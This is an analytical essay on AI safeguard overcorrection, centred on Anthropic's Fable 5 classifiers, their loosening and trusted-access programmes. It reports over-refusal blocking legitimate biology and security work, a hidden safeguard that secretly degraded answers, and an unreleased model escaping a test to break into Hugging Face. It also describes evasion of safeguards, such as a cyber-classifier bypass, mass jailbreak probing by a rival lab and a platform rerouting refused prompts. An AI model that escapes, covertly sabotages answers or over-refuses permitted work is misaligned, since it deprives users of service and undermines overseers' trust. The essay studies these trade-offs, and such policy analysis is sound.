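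- Customers who pay by usage can be charged for a blocked biology question and then again for the answer from Opus. Anthropic charges for such blocks to make organized attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It does not charge for hacking requests that the classifiers stop before any output.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. When the safeguard detected a request connected with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it would deliberately make Fable 5's answer worse without telling the user. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.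 Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it didn't want to speed up those most willing to ignore the ban.

The backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, was appalled to lose the best tools for his work in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, pointed out that people researching cancer or Alzheimer's disease also need to build AI systems. His objection is about overblocking and would apply even if Anthropic had announced every intervention.

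Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The safeguard would stay but become visible, and the spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

One likely reason for a trade-off between visibility and false positives is that people can see when a visible safeguard has blocked a request, so they can reword it until it goes through. To catch the rewordings, the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. When the safeguard is hidden, people have less information about when to reword a request.

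For someone it wrongly flags, though, a hidden safeguard is much worse. A researcher who gets a refusal can ask another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may use it in an experiment and blame the poor result on the idea. Wrongly flagged users would also have had no reason to complain, so Anthropic would have had few ways to learn from them about its mistakes. Although 0.03% of traffic is tiny, nearly all of it would have come from people who work on AI.

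In September the visible version still covered what Anthropic called "a narrow set" of tasks, including designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many computers.

### Export controls and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

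The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with "additional limitations" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The main one was a new classifier trained to stop the reported technique, which it did in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

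By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevented very little harm. The company found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic said the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed nothing that made Fable 5 unusually dangerous. If that is right, tightening the classifier was an overcorrection by the marginal test, because it blocked more ordinary programming while attackers could get almost everything it stopped from other sources.

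Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the bypass minor. The government evidently took it more seriously, at least at first. The alternative for users in June may have been no Fable 5 at all, and a programmer would probably rather have a model that sometimes falls back when asked a harmless debugging question than wait longer for a more lenient one. But earlier access is a benefit of satisfying the government, and that benefit would have been just as large if the classifier had prevented no harm.

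### Fewer biology questions blocked

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking in biology had become a running joke by August. Users also complained that harmless requests stopped sessions in the middle of a task.

Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in the first week of August. Staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, understand symptoms or study for a biology course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic therefore did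 not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

If the test traffic resembled the traffic at launch, Anthropic was willing two months later to let through about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the first classifier had diverted. That share of unnecessary blocks is high but unsurprising, because the rule covered almost all biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later applied the 85% figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would nearly agree if such requests made up most of the biology traffic. Otherwise, biology fallbacks as a whole would have fallen by less than 85%.

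More importantly, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier lets through. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The company describes the change as partly a looser boundary, which could let more dangerous requests through, and partly a classifier that is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Without the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change, nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from each.

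#### Could the narrower rule have come first?

Anthropic defends the broad block by comparing it with holding Fable 5 back until the classifier was better, which it says would have delayed users by "weeks or months". The estimate looks fair, since the rewritten classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch. The block left biologists hardly worse off than a delay would have, because they would have had only the older model either way, and everyone else got the new model sooner.

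Users were a good deal worse off than they would have been with a narrower classifier on launch day. Anthropic could presumably have written an exemption for school biology before June, since it didn't need eight weeks of public use to learn that a question about giraffes is harmless. Making an exemption that attackers can't exploit is probably harder, because skilled attackers can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against cyber misuse. It has not shown whether a similar effort in biology would have been enough.

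### Hacking and its defence in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic loosened the safeguards again with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, allowing users to ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Fable 5.1 still handed off requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or find flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches customers. Anthropic reasoned that defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. Access to source code is an imperfect proxy for good intentions, because anyone can read open-source code, but it distinguishes defenders from attackers far better than whether a request mentions hacking.

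Anthropic said that programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this reduction came from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much came from better detection.

Anthropic has defined "false positive" in two ways, which makes the claims harder to compare. In its August post on biology, it counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The second definition excludes harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of the margin, so the company could widen the margin and still report fewer false positives. It did widen the margin for Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking. The system card also includes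 a more direct comparison, in which Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of a sample of purely defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did.

For cybersecurity, unlike biology, Anthropic also published results on harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they flagged. Two outside firms then sent the model more than 13,000 prompts in total without getting a working exploit from it alone, although in four sessions testers produced one with help from a weaker model. These results are good evidence that few dangerous requests got through. They don't show that the margin needed to be so wide, because a classifier with the maximum score can't score higher when its operator makes it stricter. The marginal test requires knowing how much extra harm the last bit of strictness prevented, which is still unknown.

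Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many questions about biology and cybersecurity still go to Opus models. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, and blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, the same model as in June, although Anthropic was already selling Opus 5.5 by November. Each new version of Fable is more capable, so if the substitute stays the same, a user who is wrongly blocked loses more than at launch. A safety margin that was reasonable in June because the fallback was nearly as good becomes harder to justify as the gap grows, unless the danger of missing a harmful request grows too.

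### Access for people who prove who they are

A classifier gets the same text whether a hospital's security team or a criminal wrote it. Trusted access programmes add information about the user. If Anthropic has checked who someone is, a request that would be suspicious from a stranger is much less likely to be harmful, so the threshold can be looser for that person.

Anthropic's first such programme for security staff was free, had one level and required participants to let Anthropic store their data. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels that have existed since October. All give access to the latest Mythos models with looser safeguards.

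| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

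Applicants give up some privacy and take on some work. They need a paid account, and individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, although organizations that already have an exemption can keep that exemption for internal work. For the second level, an organization must confirm that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices. It must also prove its expertise, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic reviews applications for the third level together with the US government.

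Such checks favor established firms. A small testing company without the usual accreditations must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. An independent researcher can't get the second level, even if writing exploits is a legitimate part of the job. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic also warns approved users that the classifiers may still block work their level allows.

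Life scientists had to wait longer. For most of the summer, the typical professional biologist could not get Fable 5's help with research or apply for it. In June Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers would get access "in the coming weeks". By the beginning of September, it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government, and expected to open applications soon. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to organizations in the United States. By November researchers could apply.

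OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for scientists doing beneficial work. The programme gives less restricted access to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. Students and amateur scientists are therefore unlikely to qualify, even if their project is harmless.

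### The complaint from security staff

A week before Fable 5.1 came out, David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, argued in *The safety penalty* (2026) that safeguards designed for the general public get in the way of defenders who have to take malware apart and understand how exploits work. When a model refuses, an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack. Attackers don't have this problem because they can use openly available models that rarely refuse.

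Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to an open model, which delayed its response. Bianco adds that most organizations lack the expertise to switch so quickly. He does not name the model that refused, so the incident is evidence about commercial safeguards in general, not Fable 5 in particular.

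Bianco's argument depends on how good the open models are, and he thinks they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, blocking hacking requests on Fable takes little away from attackers, but defenders who use an open model don't lose much either. If Fable is still far ahead, its safeguards keep something valuable from attackers, but also from defenders who have no special access. His complaint is strongest if defenders rely on commercial models out of habit or company policy while attackers use whichever model they like, which may well be the usual situation.

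Some customers were also considering other suppliers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic had already said in June that it was being more conservative at first and was working to improve the safeguards over time. The changes in August and September support this.

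Those changes address complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers caught by mistake. Bianco mainly objected to blocks that Anthropic intended, which the company addresses through its verification programme. The programme's first level covers malware analysis and responding to attacks, so it would help many of the people he had in mind, provided they apply in time. A team that applies during an attack will wait about two days for a decision if Anthropic meets its target.

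## Where the comparison with earlier technologies holds and where it fails

The history of filters and takedown rules suggests an argument about AI assistants:

1. Earlier safeguards often overcorrected.
2. They did so because they relied on proxies, because people blamed operators more for misses than for wrong blocks, and because few operators measured how much legitimate use they were blocking.
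3. AI assistants share these causes.
4. So the safeguards on AI assistants probably overcorrect too.

Each premise needs qualifying. Even if they were all true, the conclusion could be false, because whether a safeguard is too strict depends on the severity of the harm it prevents.

### Which safeguards people remember

People still tell the story of AOL's filter rejecting the town name Scunthorpe, but they rarely talk about filters that blocked pornography sites and left health pages alone.

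Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 safeguards overcorrected. If half of those 100 became well known, but only 2% of the other 900 did, there would be 68 well-known safeguards, 50 of which had overcorrected. Someone who knew only about those 68 would conclude that about three-quarters of safeguards overcorrect, when the true share is a tenth.

A fair test would start from a complete list, such as every filter that American school districts installed in a given year, and count how many the districts later loosened, tightened or left alone. The familiar cases don't come from such a list. Google Shopping's word filter and the 90-milligram opioid limit are well documented because they went wrong. Even a proper count would be hard to interpret, since operators sometimes loosen a rule that was worth keeping, as Congress probably did when it abolished the seat-belt interlock. A rule that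 nobody changes may be good, or it may hurt people who never complain.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the record of almost every episode leaves out the people who gave up without complaining. Together, the two biases probably mean that the history exaggerates how many safeguards overcorrected and understates the damage done by those that did. The history is still good evidence that overcorrection happens in many fields and can last for years, but not that a safeguard picked at random is likely to be too strict.

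### Whether the causes carry over

Spam filters also rely on proxies, yet SpamProbe lost very little legitimate mail in the TREC tests. Germany's NetzDG law penalized social networks for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing legal ones, and the networks still rejected most complaints. So proxies and one-sided penalties don't always lead to overcorrection. Whether wrong blocks hurt the operator probably matters more. Customers will eventually leave an email service that loses their mail, but a host loses very little by deleting one doubtful post.

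Like earlier filters, AI assistants rely on proxies, such as the word "exploit", which also appears in requests from network defenders. Their developers' incentives are more mixed. After the June bypass, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks, whereas a student whose biology question goes unanswered can't force a withdrawal. But people pay for assistants and can switch to a competitor, which YouTube's creators can't easily do. This gives developers a commercial reason to reduce wrong blocks.

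The comparison with earlier technologies is weakest on measurement, because an AI developer can log every request its classifiers block and check a sample. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier within two months, while the CDC took three years to object clearly to the misuse of its opioid guideline.

Direct measurement of a particular safeguard is much better evidence about it than the history of earlier filters. On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.7 had become stricter without becoming safer, which would point to overcorrection even if no earlier filter had made a mistake.

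### A rare catastrophe against many wrong blocks

Most of the earlier safeguards dealt with harms much smaller than a pandemic. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic estimates how likely someone is to cause a catastrophe with a new biological weapon. As the blogger thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, for each well-resourced group that might try, Anthropic puts the chance of an attempt at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is used or escapes at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for one group. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

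The highest of these estimates is 400 times the lowest, and thezvi thinks even the highest is too low. Large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and dangerous germs have escaped by accident before. The damage is just as uncertain. Anthropic expects it could be at least ten times that of Covid-19, although it considers human extinction from a germ alone implausible.

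An invented example shows how such a risk can justify many wrong blocks. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 million harmless requests a year, and each wrong block costs the user $1 in lost time and answer quality. Suppose also that attackers would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage if they had the assistant's full help, and no chance without it. If the safeguard denies them all of that help, it prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year and costs users $100 million. It would be well worth having, even though it would prevent no catastrophe in almost every year.

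But attackers have other sources of help, including textbooks, colleagues and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Blocking the assistant removes only the danger that the assistant adds:

expected damage prevented = (chance of catastrophe with the assistant − chance without it) × damage

| Yearly chance without the assistant | Yearly chance with it | Expected damage prevented | Cost of wrong blocks |
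|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 in a million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 50 in a million | 100 in a million | $500 million | $100 million |
| 90 in a million | 100 in a million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 99 in a million | 100 in a million | $10 million | $100 million |

The catastrophe is equally bad in every row, and the attackers are equally likely to cause it if they have the assistant. In the last row, the safeguard still does ten times as much harm as it prevents, because the attackers would be almost as likely to succeed without the assistant.

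A safeguard can be worth having overall and still be too strict. In the first row, for example, a narrower classifier might remove 95% of the danger and block only 20 million harmless requests. The broader classifier would prevent another $50 million of expected damage, but blocking another 80 million harmless requests would cost $80 million. That is an overcorrection by the marginal test, even though the broader classifier prevents ten times as much damage as it costs in total.

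The $1 average may also be too low, because wrong blocks can occasionally do great harm. If one in a million of them delayed medical research worth $1 million, the average cost of a wrong block would double. Anthropic thinks AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, which is also where its classifiers have blocked the most.

### How much the assistant adds

No published figure shows which row of the table describes Fable 5. In August, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed the model could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which would put it near the top of the table. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was more cautious. It said tests had clearly shown that the company's 2025 models were too weak to help a skilled person much with dangerous research, but that the evidence for current models was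 "no longer certain". Anthropic described its strong safeguards on Fable 5 as a precaution.

Some of the danger may predate Fable 5. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that the models of that time could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. If they were right, and if comparable models can now be downloaded, blocking Fable 5 prevents only the danger it adds beyond those models.

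It is also hard to say what sort of help matters. The Risk Report cites a study in which 2025 models gave users an "uplift" of 1.42 times. thezvi isn't very worried about a speed-up of that size and worries more about people who could not do the work at all without AI. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to get much from a single conversation, because the models still had poor strategic judgement. thezvi answers that an attacker may be missing only one piece of knowledge, which one conversation could supply.

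In cybersecurity, the assistant often seems to give people little help they couldn't get elsewhere. For example, weaker models could match the results of the June bypass. So a developer that is right to block broadly in biology can still be wrong to block routine debugging.

### Misuse and missing filters in 2026

Anthropic's September account describes five cases in which people used models weaker than Fable 5 for biological research that might have contributed to weapons. These cases suggest that developers are not simply too cautious, because overly cautious safeguards should rarely let anything worrying through.

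- A platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application for making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block such work, so all of it took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks they gave mostly clerical help.
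- A customer of an account reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interference. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts who were designing new molecules.

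Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it calls the users working scientists and doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz stresses that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Some of it could have led to vaccines or painkillers. The bans might therefore have stopped five weapons programmes or none. If none, the blocked grant application was a false positive. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

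The cases are better evidence about what a classifier can do. The messages mostly lacked the information that would have distinguished a vaccine project from a weapons project, so a stricter threshold would have blocked more of both.

Anthropic also disclosed that, between May 2025 and April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had checks too weak to stop even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of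 these vendors.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse.

A clean record over 133 million exchanges does not show that the filters were unnecessary. By the rule of thumb for zero errors, it suggests only that serious misuse occurs in fewer than about 1 in 44 million exchanges. If the public had 10 billion exchanges a year with the same models, more than 200 serious cases could still occur each year. Paid contractors are also not a random sample of the public, and the search could have missed some cases.

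A classifier that is switched off blocks nothing at any threshold, so the gap doesn't show that the classifiers were too lax either. thezvi worries most that there are other gaps like it. Anthropic closed this one in April, then in June launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked exam questions about giraffes. A developer can be too strict with the public and too careless elsewhere, and a stricter public filter doesn't fix the carelessness.

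### When the other side adapts

AI safeguards are more like spam filters than web filters, because some people actively try to get past them, while most owners of web pages were not trying to fool the filters. In one case described by Anthropic, a rival AI lab that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful ones in a much larger attack. A classifier that stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks may therefore stop a much smaller share once attackers find the 1% it misses, which is a good reason for a safety margin.

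Evasion also limits what the margin can achieve. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days of its ban. It changed its service to send prompts Claude would refuse to more permissive models, and checked that none of those prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had described the task as reducing over-refusal. An honest biology student who gets a fallback response has no such system for rerouting prompts. As attackers get better at evading a filter, a growing share of its remaining blocks falls on people who aren't trying to evade it.

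### More choices than block or allow

Unlike a word filter, an assistant can ask what someone means, answer only the safe part of a question, or pass the question to a weaker model. Earlier systems also had some options between allowing and blocking, such as the spam folder, but an assistant's options are more useful because the user still gets an answer.

Passing blocked questions to a weaker model changes the calculation in the invented example. If the weaker model's answers were nearly as good and each wrong block cost 10 cents instead of $1, the safeguard would break even in the last row of the table, where the assistant adds only 1% of the danger. But the weaker model has to be safe enough to take those questions. Since August, Fable 5's blocked biology questions have gone to Opus 5, which drafted the smallpox-family application in an hour.

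Asking questions helps when an honest user has been vague, but a dishonest user can give false answers. Current models also handle the answers badly, as the tests with lawyers and network defenders showed.

### Refusals that outsiders cannot count

Open Rights Group could test British web filters from outside, but outsiders can't test an assistant on its real traffic. Researchers can send it test prompts, but whether it answers a real user may depend on the earlier conversation, the account and files that only that user has seen. Earlier overblocking was hard to notice because measurements were missing, and this is therefore a bigger problem for outsiders studying assistants than it was with web filters, even though the developer has better data than any filter company had.

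Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total doesn't show how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a more promising step, a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR studied how people use Claude. A similar arrangement could let outsiders judge a random sample of refusals. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse. Without waiting for outside access, several business customers could pool their figures and publish an error rate that no developer controlled.

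### Should caution or access come first?

Anthropic puts caution first in biology. The best argument for this is that excessive strictness is easier to undo than excessive laxity. A developer that starts too strict hears complaints within hours and can loosen the classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did, whereas one that starts too lax may learn of its mistake from an outbreak. Starting strict also lets everyone outside biology use the model in the meantime. thezvi would worry even more than Anthropic does, and considers a 2% chance of catastrophe per decade more than enough reason to prioritize prevention.

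This argument depends on the developer loosening the rule later. It also depends on the model giving attackers something they can't get elsewhere, so it is a much weaker reason to block ordinary debugging.

Bianco argues that access should come first in cybersecurity, because refusals slow down defenders while attackers can use open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, or remove the safety training from another. He writes that state-backed hackers banned by AI companies moved to models they ran themselves. He accepts that the restrictions were a reasonable tradeoff a few months earlier, when commercial models were much further ahead of open ones. Now he wants each organization to have the final say over what its AI may do, if necessary by keeping a less restricted model in reserve. His employer, Cisco, sells security products, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

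The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different fields. Bianco doesn't argue that everyone should get help with dangerous viruses. Extending his case to biology would require showing that open models are about as useful to an attacker as Fable 5, and that defenders would gain at least as much from access as attackers would. The second claim is harder to believe in biology than in software, because a software company can often fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

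Anthropic's answer for advanced biology is trusted access. It concluded from its five cases that no classifier can allow the beneficial work while preventing the harmful work, so it wants to know who the user is and keep enough data to notice misuse. Checking a user's identity and university post would not be enough, because the people in those cases were real scientists, some on state-funded projects. Someone would also have to judge the institution and the project, and a small laboratory in a country Anthropic distrusts could be refused even if its research is harmless.
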